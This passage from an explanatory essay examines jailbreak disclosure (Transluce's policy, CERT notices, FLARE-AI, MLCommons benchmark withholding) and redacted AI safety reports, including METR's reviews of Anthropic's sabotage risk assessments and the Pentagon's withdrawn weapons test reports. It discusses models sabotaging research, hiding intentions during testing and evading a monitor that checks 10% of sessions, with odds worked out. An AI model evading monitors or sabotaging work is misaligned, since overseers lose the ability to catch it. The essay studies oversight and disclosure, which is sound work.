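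Legal liability may also discourage developers from answering. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' dangers because the record could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that worry about liability explains some of the silence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak for this reason. Ignoring a report also does little to protect a company in court, because the researcher still has a dated copy of her email.

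### Whether a report leads to a fix

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to address jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, but the company's published block rate doesn't show how well the new classifier would stop other jailbreaks that work in a similar way.

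*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence on known techniques. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that develops tests for AI systems. The team selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime and privacy. They put each request to eight *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, both in plain form and using known jailbreak techniques. The results cover eleven techniques, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

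The attacks affected the smaller models much more than the larger ones. For the three smaller models, the share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points. If all eight models count equally, the average rise of 7.57 points implies that the share hardly changed on average for the five larger models. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. Some developers may have taught their models to resist known techniques, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave would expect.

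Maple and colleagues suggest other explanations. The models may have misunderstood the altered requests, or the automatic judge may have made mistakes. A model may also recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. It would then also refuse harmless requests written in the same form, much as Anthropic's new classifier blocks some ordinary coding work.

0DIN says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells protection against them, so it gains from alarming customers. Its count doesn't show how harmful the answers were. Still, if the claim is right, Anthropic had not blocked every technique that specialists already knew. In separate research, one of the two essayists combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds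 of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes research on how language models work out who is giving them instructions. Attackers can exploit mistakes in this process to get information that developers have trained the models to withhold. Charles Ye, one of the researchers, sees "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable".

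Google therefore has good reason for refusing to promise a complete fix, but that doesn't justify leaving researchers without a proper way to report jailbreaks. Engineers can use a report to block one technique while they look for a deeper solution, and they also need examples of successful attacks to develop that solution.

### Sending one report to several companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's form on the bounty site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from the research organisation MITRE had 53. Three systems let reporters remain anonymous. Only two included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. Recipients said they needed this information to judge the flaw's urgency.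 Many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The team built a single online form, also called FLARE-AI. It accepts any kind of flaw, a choice that draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues. The paper also found that reporting was not streamlined and that reports were not easy to share between organisations. Their definition of a flaw includes behaviour that breaks an unwritten safety or security policy, so researchers do not have to prove they have found a conventional software error.

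The form opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the reporter gets directions to the appropriate authorities instead of submitting the material, because even possessing it may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

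The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without sharing it, since FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. She can also have it sent to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases, and the system suggests recipients based on the models she named. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the version released in July 2026 can send reports directly into the coordination process of the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software flaws affecting several companies.

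FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried out prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Several organisations have promised to connect their own systems to it. The designers leave for later research the question of whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps developers respond faster.

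Sending a report to more people also increases the risk of a leak. The PHP embargo failed after information leaked from a limited group of insiders, and a jailbreak may be short enough to post in one message. FLARE-AI has no central store for a thief to break into, but every recipient holds a copy. A reporter can reduce the risk by sending the report only to companies whose models she has tested.

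### What happened when a coordinator wrote to the developers

An earlier case shows that a coordinator can warn several developers about a shared weakness before publishing it. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with nearly the same wording on many leading chatbots. The centre notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices but 17 days after the notice to X. The note explained in general terms how each technique worked, without giving the full prompts.

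According to the note, various developers had replied and changed their services, but its list of seven developers includes a statement from only one, the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. The CERT Coordination Center recorded that it had received no statement from the other six, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of them may have fixed the problem without saying so, but their customers could not tell from the note which chatbots were now safer.

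One of the jailbreaks, which the person who reported it had named "Inception", may have lasted much longer. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a researcher's complaint about a jailbreak of that name. He said that he had reported two jailbreaks of Claude and that Anthropic had marked them as resolved. He said he tried Inception again shortly before the company's stock market flotation, and the same prompts still worked. He also said that Anthropic did not answer his further reports. This is a second-hand account of one side of a dispute. If it is accurate, a label such as "resolved" is not reliable unless somebody outside the company repeats the test.

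Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give that job, among others, to an independent clearinghouse. It would check reporters' identities, grade jailbreaks by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. It would later help researchers publish, pay them with money from the developers, and report how long each model's fixes took. This would create a visible record of which developers ignored reports. But a clearinghouse funded by developers might hesitate to embarrass them, and the essay doesn't explain how it would stay independent.

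### Transluce's rule for deciding when to publish

A tester can also set a deadline without waiting for developers to agree on a common system. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, did this in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which took effect in August 2026. Its deadline rule treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws.

In its disclosure policy, Transluce defines a *security vulnerability* as a reproducible flaw that nearly everyone considers undesirable, that could meaningfully help malicious people cause harm soon, and that has a specific, feasible fix. Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. The two can agree on a longer delay if the developer is making an honest effort to fix the flaw.

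*Behavioural flaws* include deception, hate speech and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether silence would make the public safer.

Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak in a public chatbot on 1 September. Universal jailbreaks count as security vulnerabilities under the policy, so Transluce tells the developer, and it may also warn other companies whose models might have the same weakness. If the developer doesn't reply, Transluce can publish on 31 October. If the developer shows that it is testing a new filter but needs two more weeks, it and Transluce can agree to delay publication.

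Publishing an unrepaired jailbreak on 31 October would help some attackers, but it could still lower expected harm if many attackers would have found the jailbreak anyway and the warning led users to limit what the chatbot could do. Transluce can also reduce the number of attackers who use the jailbreak by leaving out details that would help someone make a weapon, especially if it works on an open-weight model, since nobody can patch every user's copy. Transluce may also hold back some successful prompts so it can later test whether the developer has fixed the general weakness or only blocked the published examples.

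Suppose Transluce finds that the chatbot praises almost any business plan, including one that would cost the user her savings. Knowing this helps attackers little, but users can respond right away by asking someone else for advice or choosing another product. There may be no quick fix, because the tendency could come from training the model on answers that people liked, so Transluce would have good reason to publish immediately. If the flattery began with a recent update, the developer might be able to restore the older version within days. Warning the developer privately a short time before publishing could then help, although users would remain exposed during the delay.

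Under this definition, the policy gives private notice mainly to flaws with a feasible fix, so a developer that says it has no feasible fix for a jailbreak weakens its own argument for a 60-day delay. Transluce avoids having to judge whether universal jailbreaks can be fixed by naming them as security vulnerabilities, but it would have to make that judgment for narrower ones.

Another exception lets Transluce remove personal information from what it publishes. Transluce may also skip the private warning if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbour, but their users bear the risk if a dangerous jailbreak becomes public without warning. The exception most open to abuse covers binding agreements. A developer can offer private access to a model on condition that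 Transluce stays silent, and the 60-day limit may then not apply. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as such an agreement allows.

### What MLCommons withholds from its benchmark

Publishing a benchmark raises different problems from publishing a single jailbreak, because a benchmark compares named products and collects many attacks in one place. Maple and colleagues took their techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so attackers could already find many of them. But a tested collection would save attackers the work of finding and adapting techniques. Developers could also train their models on the published prompts and improve their scores without making the models safer.

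Maple and colleagues therefore divided the material between the public and authorised reviewers.

| Material | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific techniques, prompts and code |
| Results for each model | Overall grade and the change under attack | Results by type of harm or attack |
| Results for all models together | By type of harm and attack | Every prompt, answer and score |
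| Automatic judge | Scoring rules and error rates | The models, instructions and thresholds it uses |

JailbreakBench, an older test, requires contributors to release their attacks, so anyone can repeat an experiment or notice a mistake. The MLCommons benchmark restricts access to its attacks, and an outsider has to obtain permission or trust those who have it. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

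The team decided what to release based on the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one, because nobody can withdraw a published result. For weapons capable of mass killing, they expect never to publish more than combined results for all the models. This keeps attackers from learning which model to try first, but it also keeps customers from learning which one to avoid.

They reached a different view on child sexual exploitation, which they had examined just as closely because such material has no lawful use. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help the organisations that respond to abuse, so the team expects to publish those results in a later version.

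The results are also not yet precise enough to publish. The automatic judge tends to mark safe answers as unsafe, and each category contains only 24 original requests. Maple and colleagues decided not to publish a sensitive result about a named model without a margin of error, and they could not yet calculate one that included the judge's mistakes. They therefore withheld each model's detailed results in every category, including those of little use to an attacker. A faulty measurement could unfairly label a company's model unsafe and lead customers to switch to a worse one.

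## Redacted safety reports and evaluators who see the full text

MLCommons lets authorised reviewers read attacks that it withholds from the public. Developers of the most capable models make a similar compromise with their safety reports, which describe how a model could cause serious harm and how the developer tries to prevent it. They publish the reports with some parts removed, or *redacted*, and may let a regulator or an outside evaluator read the full text.

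The port in the earlier example could publish its account of the low-sun problem without the paragraph about lamps, and show the safety regulator the original. The regulator could confirm that the missing paragraph would help a saboteur, and that the port wasn't hiding a list of complaints it had ignored. Readers of the public version would have to trust the regulator on both points.

### What the law lets developers remove

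California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report with each new release of a *frontier model*, one of the largest and most capable AI models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may redact text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years.

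New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's original text, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "appropriate redactions" and let two state bodies ask for a nearly complete copy of a developer's safety protocol. The state amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

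Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks them to write a framework and a report on each model that poses a "systemic risk", and to send both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models.

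| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | In the 2025 text: public safety, trade secrets, privacy, other laws | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
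| Who may see the original | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it | In the 2025 text: the attorney general and the homeland security division, on request | The AI Office |

The EU code guarantees the public the least information of the three, but it is the only one under which an official routinely receives the full document. In California, the original stays in the developer's files unless someone with legal power demands it. A developer there can therefore publish a redacted report that no outsider has compared with the original.

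In California, reports of serious safety incidents go to officials but not to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity.

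### Five missing passages

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, completed in early 2026, shows what one developer redacted. It examines *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or undermining safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic gave the full text of its sabotage risk report to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security".

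METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether the published reasons were convincing, and whether any missing passage was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report. It also weighed the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency. It concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

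Only one of the five redactions was meant to keep information from people who might cause harm. This count doesn't reflect how long or important each passage was, but the security argument for redaction evidently doesn't cover most of them. The case for the other four depends on a company's ordinary interest in keeping its methods from competitors, which this report's standard doesn't measure.

An earlier trial of the process, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. METR (2025) similarly found the report's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

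### Evidence that never reached the page

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic answered many of them privately, and METR did not judge whether each answer should have been in the public report. For example, METR thought the report needed more analysis of why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. It dropped this objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause, but the published review doesn't give the cause, so readers can't check whether METR should have been satisfied.

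In other cases the review gave the public more information than Anthropic's report had. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR also reported that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. METR was therefore slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors in the other experiments.

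A report without redactions can also depend on evidence that readers never see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked redactions of the kind METR reviewed in the sabotage report, but it relied partly on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Redaction rules, such as California's, apply to text a developer has written and then removed, so a developer can avoid a redaction by leaving an awkward fact out of the document from the start.

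Readers can still catch some problems by comparing public documents. To support its view that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job, Anthropic cited a staff survey in which none of 16 participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its system card, the technical description published with the model, shows that three participants had at first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Few people would read both documents closely enough to find the discrepancy.

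The private exchange also improved the public report. Anthropic revised it after seeing METR's first review, and METR then withdrew two objections it had considered significant and six minor ones. METR still doubted Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions during testing.

METR's review also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's defences. Monitoring coverage of the coding agent Claude Code was only 10%, and METR recommended raising it to nearly 100%. The figure may be of little use to a model or an employee trying to escape notice. If the monitor has a 10% chance of checking each session and always detects misbehaviour in the sessions it checks, a model that misbehaves in 20 sessions has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of escaping detection. The odds can be public if nobody can predict which sessions the monitor will check, as with the defender who tosses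 a coin for each picture. The review ends with a canary string, a marker that helps developers keep a document out of future models' training data.

### Two versions of one estimate

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a shortened public statement can leave a different impression from the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that it seemed plausible the true figure exceeded two.

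METR read both versions. It used figures from the private one to calculate that a leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

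Knowing that Anthropic was unsure of its estimate would not help an attacker, so it is hard to see a security reason for leaving that out. The omission also made the company look more clearly on the safe side of its own threshold. It may have resulted from condensing a long argument, and the published sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. METR could point out the difference because it had the private version, but someone who read only the public version would have had no reason to suspect any doubt.

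### When most of the evidence is missing

METR published its own estimate on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test results. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

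Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company explained that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information they protected.

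Readers were left with a calculation based on an index that combines many test scores. It showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's method, and it was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the acceleration is much less obvious from public models alone. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the full result or read METR's strongest reasons for believing it.

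Anthropic's reason for the redactions combines a safety argument with a commercial one. A company that believes faster AI development is dangerous can sincerely classify its trade secrets as hazards, because releasing them would help competitors speed up. The same redactions also protect its lead. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR could separate intellectual property from public safety as reasons for redacting each passage. When a company gives one reason that covers both, readers cannot tell how much it would have released if it had no competitors.

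### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team, from METR, on 15 October. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

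Those terms give METR more freedom than before. Its earlier reviews depended on Anthropic's permission, even when Anthropic changed little. The table below shows the terms for four documents METR published in 2026, including METR (2026) on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| Document | What Anthropic could do | What is known of its use |
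|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March | Veto or redact | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
| Summary of tests on Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, October | Veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

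Anthropic used its powers more when it could only redact than when it had a veto. This probably has more to do with what was being reviewed than with the terms of the review, because the November assessment drew on far more internal data than the earlier reviews did. METR had started that work in August, two months before the announcement. Still, the redactions were far from narrow, and a developer without a veto can still remove the evidence that would persuade a reader.

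On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each organisation investigates an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. There is little reason to delay a finding that OpenAI's tests are inadequate, unlike a finding about a flaw that it is still repairing.

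The access OpenAI gives is also narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers also thought the programme fell far short of that promise.

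Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a plan for a team of six to spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. The team would look at training, OpenAI's tests and models in use inside the company, and examine whether a monitor could spot the relevant reasoning. Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about access. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

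If Meinke is right, the restriction could matter more than any redaction. An evaluator who has seen the redacted text can tell readers whether it was important, but Apollo cannot judge records it never gets to open. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports concerns that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. A favourable report under those limits could reassure the public about parts of OpenAI that nobody had checked. As a protection, Apollo had secured OpenAI's agreement in advance that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

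### Depending on the company for access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

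METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. It took no payment for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But an evaluator of frontier models needs access to them, and a developer can replace an evaluator that becomes too critical. An evaluator that expects to be replaced for its criticism might soften its conclusions before the developer redacts anything, and a right to disclose redactions would not reveal that.

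METR has not simply deferred to Anthropic so far. It has publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, doubted one of the main claims in the sabotage report and found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. But none of these findings forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model. For both the sabotage report and the August report's section on automated research, METR also agreed with the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low. A harder test would be a finding that a model was too dangerous to release, because the developer would then have far more to gain from limiting access or disputing what was confidential.

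Giving evaluators the full text also creates another target for thieves, because an evaluator who has read several developers' unredacted reports may know about weaknesses in all of their defences. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may discuss an unreleased model, and they must use a codename. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. An evaluator's files may also stay sensitive for much longer than the details of a flaw that developers can patch within weeks.

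A government could check a disputed redaction without relying on the developer's goodwill. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the unredacted text that developers must keep would show whether a redacted report had misled readers. California's attorney general enforces the law but would need a reason to investigate. An evaluator can provide one by stating publicly that a redacted passage changes the conclusion. At the federal level, Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in the November assessment as a condition of having it at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

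## The Pentagon's public weapon test reports

Developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves what to remove from a safety report. For American weapons, Congress requires a Pentagon office to report every year on how new weapons performed in realistic tests, and to produce a version that is neither secret nor restricted. In July 2026 the Department of Defense took 25 years of these reports off its public website. It said that rivals could use AI to work out American weaknesses by combining harmless facts from the reports.

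### Why Congress created the test office

American troops in Vietnam fought with M16 rifles that jammed. The military knew about the problem but rushed to issue the rifles without fixing it. The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun later failed in tests. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an independent test office. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, recount this history in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

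The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, heads the office. Govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, meant to show whether typical military users could fight with the weapon. The director is a civilian who needs the Senate's approval and works independently of the officials who buy weapons. The armed services do most of the testing, but they must give the director their results and any records the director wants to see.

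Officials told CNN, in a story KTVZ carried, that the office cannot stop a weapon program when the weapon fails its tests. A bad result matters only if someone with power over the budget reads it and acts, so the director reports to Congress as well as to the Pentagon. Since 1994, a director who sends Congress a classified report has also had to send an unclassified one.

### Off the web but still in print

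The Department stopped posting the reports online after the attacks of September 2001. Tom Christie, the director at the time, later described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back on the web, since the law already let the office put sensitive findings in a classified version.

While the reports were off the office's website, anyone could still ask for a printed copy. One publisher sold electronic access, and two nonprofits posted material from the reports on their own sites. A foreign intelligence service could easily have obtained the reports, so the removal mostly inconvenienced people with less time and money. The reports eventually returned to the office's site, which by May 2026 listed every one since 2000.

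### Two versions in 2022

In December 2021 the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced that the next report would have a public version and a fuller one for Congress and the Department. The fuller version would be marked *controlled unclassified information*, a label for material that is not secret but that only certain people may see. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*, O'Toole wanted to give lawmakers details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". The Department's lawyers had told him this was legal, though he admitted that it did not really meet the spirit of the law. He also said that the armed services would decide what to restrict, so the organisations whose weapons had done badly could choose which results the public saw.

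The public and restricted versions both came out in January 2022. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* lists 22 programmes whose chapters in the public version carried notes about missing material. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit watchdog, then obtained the restricted version and gave it to Breaking Defense, which found restricted passages on 58 programmes. These included the F-35 fighter, the most expensive weapons programme in American history. Its public chapter had no such note, so readers had no sign that anything was missing.

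| Programme | What only the restricted version contained |
|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | The number of known defects, how often aircraft were fit to fly, the engine shortage, the weapons it carries |
| CH-53K helicopter | Handling in bad conditions, load capacity, reliability, ability to survive attack |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | How well the combat system detects, tracks and defeats the threats it was built for |
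| CMV-22B transport aircraft | Early findings on its vulnerability to weapons, and all of the office's recommendations |
| IVAS combat goggles | All details of performance |
| Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture | The full list of contractors |

Breaking Defense examined the F-35 chapter closely and found nothing that would surprise people who followed the programme. Earlier reports had included the same kinds of figures, witnesses had described the engine shortage in congressional hearings, and the aircraft's weapons were listed online. The restricted text also showed that the programme had not budgeted enough to retest old functions whenever it changed the software, which is embarrassing but would not show an enemy which function will fail.

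Dan Grazier, then a fellow at POGO, reached the same conclusion. He accepted that some facts about the F-35 should stay secret, such as how visible it is to radar, the specifics of its cyber weaknesses and anything that would help an enemy exploit a defect. He thought none of the removed details needed to be secret. Grazier campaigns for openness, but Breaking Defense's own comparison supports him on the F-35.

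It does not settle the matter for the other 57 programmes. An enemy planning to attack a carrier would want to know how well its combat system tracks incoming threats, and early findings on how a transport aircraft stands up to weapons sound useful too. The services may have had a good case for labelling some of these passages, but if so, they weakened it by giving the same label to a list of weapons that anyone could look up.

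The greater concern in Responsible Statecraft (2022) was material that the office left out of both versions because it knew what the services did and did not want it to discuss. Congressional staff could compare the two versions and see each deletion, but they could not tell from either one which subjects the office had avoided. METR faced a similar difficulty when it reviewed Anthropic's unredacted risk report.

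### The return to one report

In a letter that R Street published as *Coalition to Pentagon*, groups from across the political spectrum asked the office to publish all its unclassified findings. In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that a director who submits a restricted report must also submit a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". This closed the gap that O'Toole's lawyers had found.

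The next report, in January 2023, had a single, public version. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* quotes the new director, Nickolas Guertin, as saying that the single version complied with the spirit and the letter of the law. He still defended the earlier arrangement because it had let the office tell Congress and the Department more. His defense was reasonable, since an author who expects foreign readers may be less candid with all readers.

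The IVAS goggles display maps and targeting information in front of a soldier's eyes. In 2022, readers of the public report learned nothing about how well the goggles worked. The 2023 report said that most soldiers who tried them had at least one symptom such as dizziness, headaches or nausea, that they did better in simulated combat with their old equipment, and that a test in mid-2022 had shown no improvement on earlier defects. A year earlier, only Congress and the Pentagon could read about those defects. The Army and Microsoft, which makes the goggles, had agreed on new variants meant to fix the problems before the 2023 report came out, so its publication did not prompt the agreement.

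### The removal of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a secure site. Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the Department issues to military, government and contractor personnel after an FBI background check.

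In a statement quoted by POGO, the Department called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the reasoning that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and critical infrastructure.

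POGO says the removal appears to break the law, citing a provision that requires the Department to post reports to Congress on a public website. The provision's text on govinfo is weaker than POGO suggests. It applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and exempts any information the defence secretary decides to withhold in the interest of national security. In its present form it covers only reports submitted after December 2013, so it leaves out roughly the older half of the collection. The separate duty to give Congress an unrestricted version has no such exemption. The Department would have to explain why documents it wrote so that they would need no access controls now require a card reader. The Department says it will keep meeting its legal obligations, according to a summary of a Federal News Network story in ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to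 Enhance Security*.

The same month, the Department refused to let the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, publish its yearly F-35 report. The Department declared the whole document controlled unclassified information. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) reports that this had not happened in two decades of such reviews. The test office and the GAO had been the two main public sources on major weapons programmes.

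### The case for secrecy

The Department argues that reports can be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone. In an invented example, one report says that a ship's radar needs frequent repairs in hot weather, a budget document shows that the Navy has cut its order for the spare part, and a local newspaper announces that the ship is leaving for the Persian Gulf in July. An enemy who reads all three knows when and where the ship's radar is likely to fail.

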